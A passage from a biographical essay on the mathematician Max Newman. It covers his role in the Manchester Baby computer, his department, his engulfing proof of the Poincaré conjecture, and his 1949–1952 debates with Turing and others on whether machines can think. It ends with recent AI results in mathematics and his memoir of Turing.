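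Much of the argument depends on a 1975 paper in which Williams recalled that he and Kilburn had known nothing about computers until Newman and Turing "took us by the hand" and taught them the basics, comparing the places in a memory to houses. Napper replies that the paper is entertaining but full of mistakes, that Turing did not join the department until after the Baby had run, and that Kilburn remembered no such lesson. A report that Kilburn wrote in December 1947 also shows a much better grasp of computers than such basic teaching would have given him.

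Williams had, however, given a more careful account in a letter of 1972. There he mentioned only Newman, who had given "a few lectures" on addresses, the accumulator and the test instruction. Williams wrote that this was the first he had heard of how a computer was organised, and that the Baby was the simplest machine built on these principles, except that it subtracted. His account closely matches Newman's talk of March 1948, and he had little reason to give away credit that was already his. It is good evidence of what he himself learned, but weaker evidence of what Kilburn learned, and Kilburn did most of the design. Kilburn had also attended Turing's lectures on the ACE in London in the winter of 1946–47, and said in old age that he had no idea where his knowledge came from. Teaching the engineers also does not amount to leading them, and Williams said in a 1976 interview that Newman's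 explanation had taken "all of half an hour".

According to Good's notes from the time, which are more useful than anyone's memory, he drew a block diagram of a possible computer on 3 June 1947. Newman and Rees approved it with small changes, and a week later Newman passed it to Kilburn, six months before Kilburn's own report. It is unclear how much Kilburn used the diagram, but the engineers were plainly not working in isolation.

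Copeland (2011) argues in *The Manchester Computer* that the Baby's logical design was "virtually identical" to a Princeton design of 1946. ETHW also finds a strong Princeton influence, though it credits Kilburn with an unusual choice of instructions for jumping to another part of the program. If Copeland is right, Kilburn loses much of the credit for the logical design, most of it to von Neumann's group. Newman and Good, who had already chosen the Princeton design for Manchester, would have passed it on. Copeland still credits Williams and Kilburn with the memory and the engineering that put Manchester ahead of Princeton.

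Anderson makes a convincing case that Newman started computing at Manchester and that his group helped the engineers. It is harder to call Newman the leader of the work on the Baby, because there is little sign that he directed it and he originally planned to buy the memory from America. In 1947 the American computer designer Harry Huskey called the computer the "Newman-Williams machine", a name that fairly credits both professors but leaves out Kilburn.

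### Why Newman stepped back

In October 1948 Blackett invited Sir Ben Lockspeiser, chief scientist at the Ministry of Supply, to see the Baby. Within weeks the government commissioned the Manchester company Ferranti to build a commercial version. Peter Hilton, in the obituary reproduced by the IEEE Computer Society, remembered Newman announcing that they were ready to build the Mark I and that "any further bright ideas will go into Mark II". Ferranti delivered its machine in February 1951, and Newman spent the £20,000 construction money on a building to house it. By then he had withdrawn from the project. Good and Rees had already left, apparently put off by how much work programming took.

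Anderson says Newman withdrew because the work had become mainly engineering. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, Newman, like Blackett, objected to the use of the computer in developing nuclear weapons, and stepped back as the government took a closer interest. Both explanations may be true, but the article does not quote Newman on his reasons. He had wanted a computer for mathematics, so the change in the work might have been reason enough.

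### The department

Newman had more lasting control over his other aim. He ran pure mathematics alongside Sydney Goldstein, the professor of applied mathematics, and his appointments included the algebraist Bernhard Neumann and the number theorist J. W. S. Cassels. He chose people mainly for their research, but he also took care over teaching. According to Hilton, he drew up detailed syllabuses and had the whole department check every proposed examination question, which had to come with a model answer. Hilton thought he managed all this by quiet diplomacy rather than orders.

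Newman also founded the British Mathematical Colloquium with Whitehead and the geometer William Hodge. This regular conference for the country's mathematicians first met in Manchester in 1949. He was president of the London Mathematical Society in 1950–51 and of the Mathematical Association, which is concerned with teaching, in 1959.

In 1958 the Royal Society awarded Newman its Sylvester medal for his work on combinatorial topology, Boolean algebras (the algebra of "and", "or" and "not") and mathematical logic. Wylie and Good date the award to 1959, and the IEEE Computer Society gives both 1959 and 1968, but MacTutor's *Winners of the Sylvester Medal of the Royal Society of London* lists awards every three years at this time, in 1955, 1958 and 1961. The University of Hull gave Newman an honorary doctorate in 1968, which may explain the later date.

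In 1962 the London Mathematical Society gave him its De Morgan medal. Its president, Mary Cartwright, praised his system of elementary moves, his clarity as a writer and speaker, and two results about fixed points. One was an early step towards solving the fifth problem on Hilbert's 1900 list. The other was a simpler proof of a difficult theorem that she and J. E. Littlewood had found while studying differential equations. She also said that Manchester owed its computer "at least in part" to his interest and advocacy, which is still a fair assessment.

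Newman retired in 1964 and spent the next three years at the Australian National University, Rice University in Texas, and then in Australia again. He also taught at Warwick and held visiting posts in the United States until 1970.

### The Poincaré conjecture

After retiring, Newman had time for a problem he had failed to solve before the war. Any loop on the surface of a ball can shrink to a point without leaving the surface, but a loop that goes round the hole of a ring-shaped surface cannot. The sphere is the only closed surface (finite and without an edge) on which every loop can shrink. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether the three-dimensional sphere is likewise the only closed three-dimensional manifold on which every loop can shrink. In a higher dimension *n*, loops are not enough, so the conjecture also requires that spheres of every dimension below *n* can shrink.

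At Princeton in 1937–38 Newman thought he had a proof, but it contained an error. A few years earlier, Whitehead had published a proof and then found a counterexample to part of his argument.

The problem was easier in higher dimensions, where there is more room to move things. Around 1960 Stephen Smale proved the conjecture for smooth manifolds of dimension above four. John Stallings and Christopher Zeeman used a different method, called engulfing, to prove it for manifolds cut into simplexes.

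Engulfing starts with a small open ball inside the manifold and a network of lower dimension, made of edges, triangles and so on. The ball is stretched, without tearing or overlapping itself, until it contains the whole network. Because everything of lower dimension in the manifold can shrink, the network can slide into the ball. As it slides it sweeps out a track, and the ball can grow back along this track, as an amoeba puts out an arm, until it contains the network. The track may cross itself, but there is enough room to deal with this if the network has at least three dimensions fewer than the manifold.

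The proof of the conjecture uses two networks in the manifold. The first consists of all the simplexes up to some dimension *p*. The second, of dimension *q* = *n* − *p* − 1, runs through the gaps in the first. One open ball expands to contain the first network, and another expands to contain the second. Every other point of the manifold lies on a line joining the two networks, so the balls can expand along these lines until together they cover the manifold. The conjecture follows because a closed manifold that two open balls can cover is a sphere.

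The argument needs *p* and *q* to be at most *n* − 3, while their sum is *n* − 1. In five dimensions both can be 2. In four dimensions neither could be more than 1, but they would have to add up to 3, so the method fails.

Newman wanted to prove the result for topological manifolds, which need not come with a division into simplexes. Without one, the balls have no ready-made networks to engulf. Each small region looks like ordinary space and can be divided on its own, but the divisions of overlapping regions may not match. In "The Engulfing Theorem for Topological Manifolds" (1966), Newman showed that engulfing still works, and the conjecture follows for all topological manifolds of dimension above four. He was 69 when the paper appeared, and Hilton admired his command of ideas that were then new. The remaining cases needed different methods. Michael Freedman proved the four-dimensional case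 in 1982, and Grigori Perelman proved Poincaré's original conjecture in 2002–03.

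## What Newman said about thinking machines, 1949 to 1955

Between 1949 and 1952 Newman took part in several discussions about whether a computer could think. Records survive of what he said at a Manchester seminar, in a BBC talk and a BBC radio debate. He was more cautious than Turing, but he did not accept the arguments that a machine could never think.

### The Manchester seminar

On 27 October 1949 the philosopher Dorothy Emmet brought mathematicians, physiologists and philosophers together at Manchester University to discuss the mind and the computing machine. Newman and Turing came, as did Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon who had declared in June that when people say wireless valves think, "we may despair of language". Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had moved to a chair of social studies, wrote the main paper, which Blum (2010) prints in *Michael Polanyi*.

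Polanyi started from Gödel's theorem. A person who follows the proof can see that a certain statement is true, even though the formal system leaves it undecided, and can add it as an axiom. The enlarged system has another undecided statement, which the person can also recognise as true and add, and so on without end. Polanyi concluded that no set of rules could capture this procedure, so only a mind, not a machine, could carry it out.

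Newman replied that the new statements come from a definite rule. Gödel's proof gives exact instructions for taking any list of axioms and writing down a statement that they leave undecided. A machine can follow these instructions, add the statement to its list and start again. Polanyi accepted this in his book *Personal Knowledge* (1958), though he credited Turing, who had studied such repeated additions in his doctoral thesis.

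A defender of Polanyi could answer that a machine running the recipe under one fixed program is itself a formal system, so there must be a true statement it never reaches. But the statement is true only if the system is consistent, and people have no infallible way of knowing whether it is consistent either.

Newman did not think logic could settle the matter. According to the notes of the meeting, published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, by Turing and others, he said that the matter "must rest on a belief that a machine cannot do anything radically new", and that this was something to work on by experiment. Newman more probably meant that the opponents of machine thought depended on this belief, since he questioned a very similar claim in 1951, although Blum takes him to have conceded the belief himself. Newman thought the interesting case was whether a machine could have written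 Gödel's original paper. To invent his method, Gödel had to see that numbers could stand for formulas and proofs, so that a statement of arithmetic could in effect assert that it had no proof. Newman thought this seemed to require "an original set of syntheses".

J. Z. Young complained that working with other disciplines had not yet helped him to ask the right questions about the brain. Newman suggested that physiologists start as the atomists had, with a "billiard ball" hypothesis that was obviously wrong but gave them somewhere to begin. The physiologists could at least eliminate the crude models. Newman also wondered how someone might work out a computer's design from the outside, and whether the same methods would work on a brain.

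The notes are a rough draft by an unnamed member of the philosophy department, so they are a better guide to Newman's arguments than to his exact words. In *Discussion on the Mind and the Computing Machine, 27 October 1949*, Hodges regards the meeting as a stimulus for Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which introduced what people now call the Turing test. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) describes a second meeting that December. A guest mentioned in a postcard that Newman was there and joked that a digital computer might have sorted out the arguments, but did not record what Newman said.

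### The 1951 talk and Lovelace's dictum

In May and June 1951 the BBC broadcast five talks on computers on the Third Programme, its radio service for serious music and ideas. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, puts the service's usual audience for a programme at around 90,000. Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, spoke first. Newman followed on 8 May and Turing a week later.

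Newman explained that computers get their power from repetition. If a machine needed 100,000 instructions to do 100,000 sums, he said, the person punching the tape might as well do the sums by hand. Jones points out the tape could still be worth making, because people could reuse it with different data. But the test instruction, which Newman had described to the Royal Society in 1948, makes such a long tape unnecessary.

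Programmers already spoke of machines "obeying" instructions and "choosing" between alternatives, and Newman warned his listeners not to take these words literally. The machine obeys an instruction just as a train obeys the points, the movable rails at a junction, going to Crewe if they are set one way and to Macclesfield if they are set the other.

He nevertheless thought that a dictum Hartree had quoted "needs to be received with some reserve". In the 1840s Ada Lovelace had written that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical general-purpose computer, could not originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Hartree quoted this as a limit, meaning that the machine can do *only* what we know how to order it to perform. Newman answered that a fairly short program can lead to operations so complex that even its author cannot predict their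 course.

Jones finds the comparison with the train potentially misleading, because anyone can work out a train's route in advance. But Newman's two points are compatible, since a process can follow fixed rules at every step and still be hard to predict. One such process halves a whole number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this with each result until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, this takes ten steps, but starting from 27 it takes 111 and climbs as high as 9,232, which a person could hardly guess from the rule and the starting number alone.

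Hartree accepted the dictum and insisted that the machine works "literally and blindly", even when it changes its own instructions. Turing rejected it. He agreed that a machine does only what we order it to do, but said we need not know the consequences of our orders, just as a gardener need not understand how a seed germinates. If a program did something interesting that nobody had expected, he would say the machine had originated something.

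Newman's position was between the two, and it was the easiest to defend. Unpredictable programs refute the claim that people always know what they are ordering a machine to do, but they do not show that the machine is original, because dice are unpredictable too. Newman stopped there, saying that the end of a talk was no place to start on such a controversial subject.

### Learning, concepts and mosaics

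Newman returned to the subject in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, a radio discussion with Turing, Jefferson and the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The BBC broadcast it on 14 January 1952 and repeated it on 23 January. Copeland, who prints the script, calls the programme the earliest known recorded discussion of artificial intelligence.

Jefferson asked Newman whether a machine could get better with practice. Newman described a program for solving a chess problem in which White must force mate in two moves:

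1. The machine chooses a first move for White at random. (The Ferranti Mark 1 had a random number generator, which the University of Manchester credits to Turing.)
2. It works out everything that could follow from the move.
3. If the move does not force mate, the machine prints that it is wrong and stops.
4. If the move does force mate, the machine prints it as the solution. It also replaces its own instruction to choose at random with an instruction to try that move.

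Suppose White has 30 possible moves and only one is right. The program does not record its failures, so on average it needs 30 runs to find that move. From then on it gives the answer at once. Newman thought this "can fairly be called learning", and stressed that the programmer did not need to know the solution.

This is a very limited kind of learning, because the machine has learned the answer to one problem and is no better at the next. Jefferson said that people carry what they learn over to other problems. Braithwaite thought that a machine able to learn from experience in general would need something like appetites to direct its attention. Still, the example made an impression on Jefferson. Blum prints notes of a lecture Jefferson gave that February, which include a very similar account of a machine learning a chess solution. According to the notes, he also said that machines could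 think "of a sort" but could not produce anything new.

Newman thought that inventing a concept was much harder than solving chess problems. His example was the general idea of number. Whole numbers count things, real numbers measure lengths, and complex numbers involve the square root of −1. The Greeks had separate words for whole numbers and for the quantities we call real numbers, but no single idea that covered both. Mathematicians had only recently formed an exact general notion. They could not form it by sorting things according to a known property, because they first had to create the concept. Newman asked how a machine could do this if its programmer did not already have the concept.

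Turing suggested that the machine could put words together more or less at random and give each combination marks for merit. Newman asked whether this would take far too long. Turing agreed that it would be "shockingly slow", but thought the machine could start with something easy, such as grouping rain, hail, snow and sleet as "precipitation", and improve its methods as it went. Much of the difficulty lies in recognising merit, and Turing did not explain how the machine would do this.

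Newman was equally critical of a common argument on the other side. When people discover that computers only add, multiply and use the results to decide what to do next, they tend to say that this is not thinking. He compared them to a visitor who looks at the mosaics in the churches of Ravenna through binoculars and decides that they are not pictures, just coloured stones and cement. Simple parts can make a complex design, and Newman said it was not obvious what limit there was to the "patterns of thought" that machines could imitate. The comparison answers the objection, but it does not show that any particular machine thinks.

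Jefferson also wanted a machine that could refuse a program out of dislike. Newman said he could easily write a routine that printed such a refusal, but Jefferson would rightly call it a childish trick. The trick reminded Newman of passages in the Bible that had worried him as a boy, where people do something so that a prophecy may come true. He admitted it was hard to say what would count as a serious answer.

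### Speed and chess

Newman complained that the others spent too much time on "hypothetical future machines". He argued that anyone can say a machine could do something, but the machine also has to finish in a reasonable time. He could write a program in an hour or two that found the best move in chess by analysing every possible variation, but the Manchester machine would need thousands of millions of years to run it. He thought it "most unlikely" that engineers could ever make computers more than a thousand or two times faster, and called it science fiction to suppose that future machines would do such runs almost instantly. Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty, but suspected that the problem was less serious than it looked because brains think in a reasonable time.

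Newman underestimated how fast computers would become. The Ferranti Mark 1 took about 1.2 milliseconds to carry out a simple instruction, or roughly 800 instructions a second. The CDC 6600, an American computer of 1964, already exceeded his limit, at about three million operations a second. By 2025 El Capitan, a supercomputer in California, performed about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, some two million billion times as many as the Mark 1. It could do a thousand million years of the Mark 1's work in about 15 seconds. Much of the gain comes from using many processors at once, but even a single modern processor is millions of times faster than the Mark 1.

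His chess example still holds, but only because the task is far larger than he thought. In 1950 the American mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that a player usually has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities. A game of 40 moves by each side gives 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰. If El Capitan could check one complete game with every operation, it would need about 10⁹⁴ years. A better program would analyse each position only once, but Shannon estimated that there are about 10⁴³ positions, which would take more than 10¹⁷ years at the same rate.

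Chess programs now beat the best human players by searching only a small, well-chosen part of the possible variations. Newman thought mathematicians worked in a similar way.

### Newman's test

Near the end of the discussion Newman asked what was "the nearest thing to straight computing" that existing machines perhaps could not do. He answered that it was solving problems "for which no method is known", as human mathematicians do. He considered this a much more modest aim than inventing new concepts.

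Newman said that a mathematician with a new problem thinks about it for a few seconds or a few years, trying out analogies with solved problems, until an idea comes. If it fails, the mathematician has to wait for another. This is a little like the chess program trying one move after another, but a good mathematician's ideas are not random, and one of the first few has a fair chance of working. If a machine could imitate "this sudden pounce on an idea", Newman believed, everyone would agree that it had begun to think, even if it had no appetites and did not worry about income tax.

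Copeland named this "Newman's test", but describes it as solving a problem for which no effective method *exists*. Newman's own wording is better, because printing the right answer is a trivial method for any single yes-or-no question, even if nobody knows which answer is right.

In 2026 AI systems solved several famous problems of this kind. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz,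 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The Riemann proof is therefore partly a human achievement, and it is hard to say who had which idea. A third result is better evidence of a pounce. By July an AI model called Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Terence Tao, 2026) notes that the counterexample is very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The model must have had some way of choosing what to try, like Newman's mathematician, and on any ordinary reading of Newman's words, machines have passed his test. Nobody can say how closely the model's way of choosing resembles what happens in a person's head, but Jefferson admitted in 1952 that physiologists could not explain the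 human pounce either.

His further prediction, that everyone would then agree that machines had begun to think, has not come true. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI could solve major problems, but called solving them only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They were writing about the purpose of mathematics rather than the meaning of "think", but their statement shows that people can accept the results and still feel that something is missing. Turing had foreseen part of the difficulty in the 1952 discussion, when he said that people stop calling a process thinking once they can see how it works, and regard it as "unimaginative donkey-work".

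In the 1949 notes and the 1952 script, Newman dealt only with what machines could do and how anyone would know. He gave no warning about dangerous machines. Turing touched on that subject in his 1951 talk, saying that machines might come to think more intelligently than people and that this "can give us anxiety".

### The memoir of Turing

After Turing died in June 1954, Newman wrote the Royal Society's memoir of him, published in 1955. He identified Turing's central problem as "the extent and the limitations of mechanistic explanations", a phrase that Copeland uses to sum up Turing's work as a whole. Whether machines can think is clearly part of that problem, but Newman illustrated it with two results from the beginning and end of Turing's career: the proof that mathematics cannot be completely mechanised, and the theory of how chemical reactions could produce the patterns of living things.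 Newman praised Turing for approaching the problem by proving limited results instead of discussing general principles. By that standard, the work on machine intelligence ranked lower, because in 1955 it still consisted mostly of arguments about machines that nobody had built.
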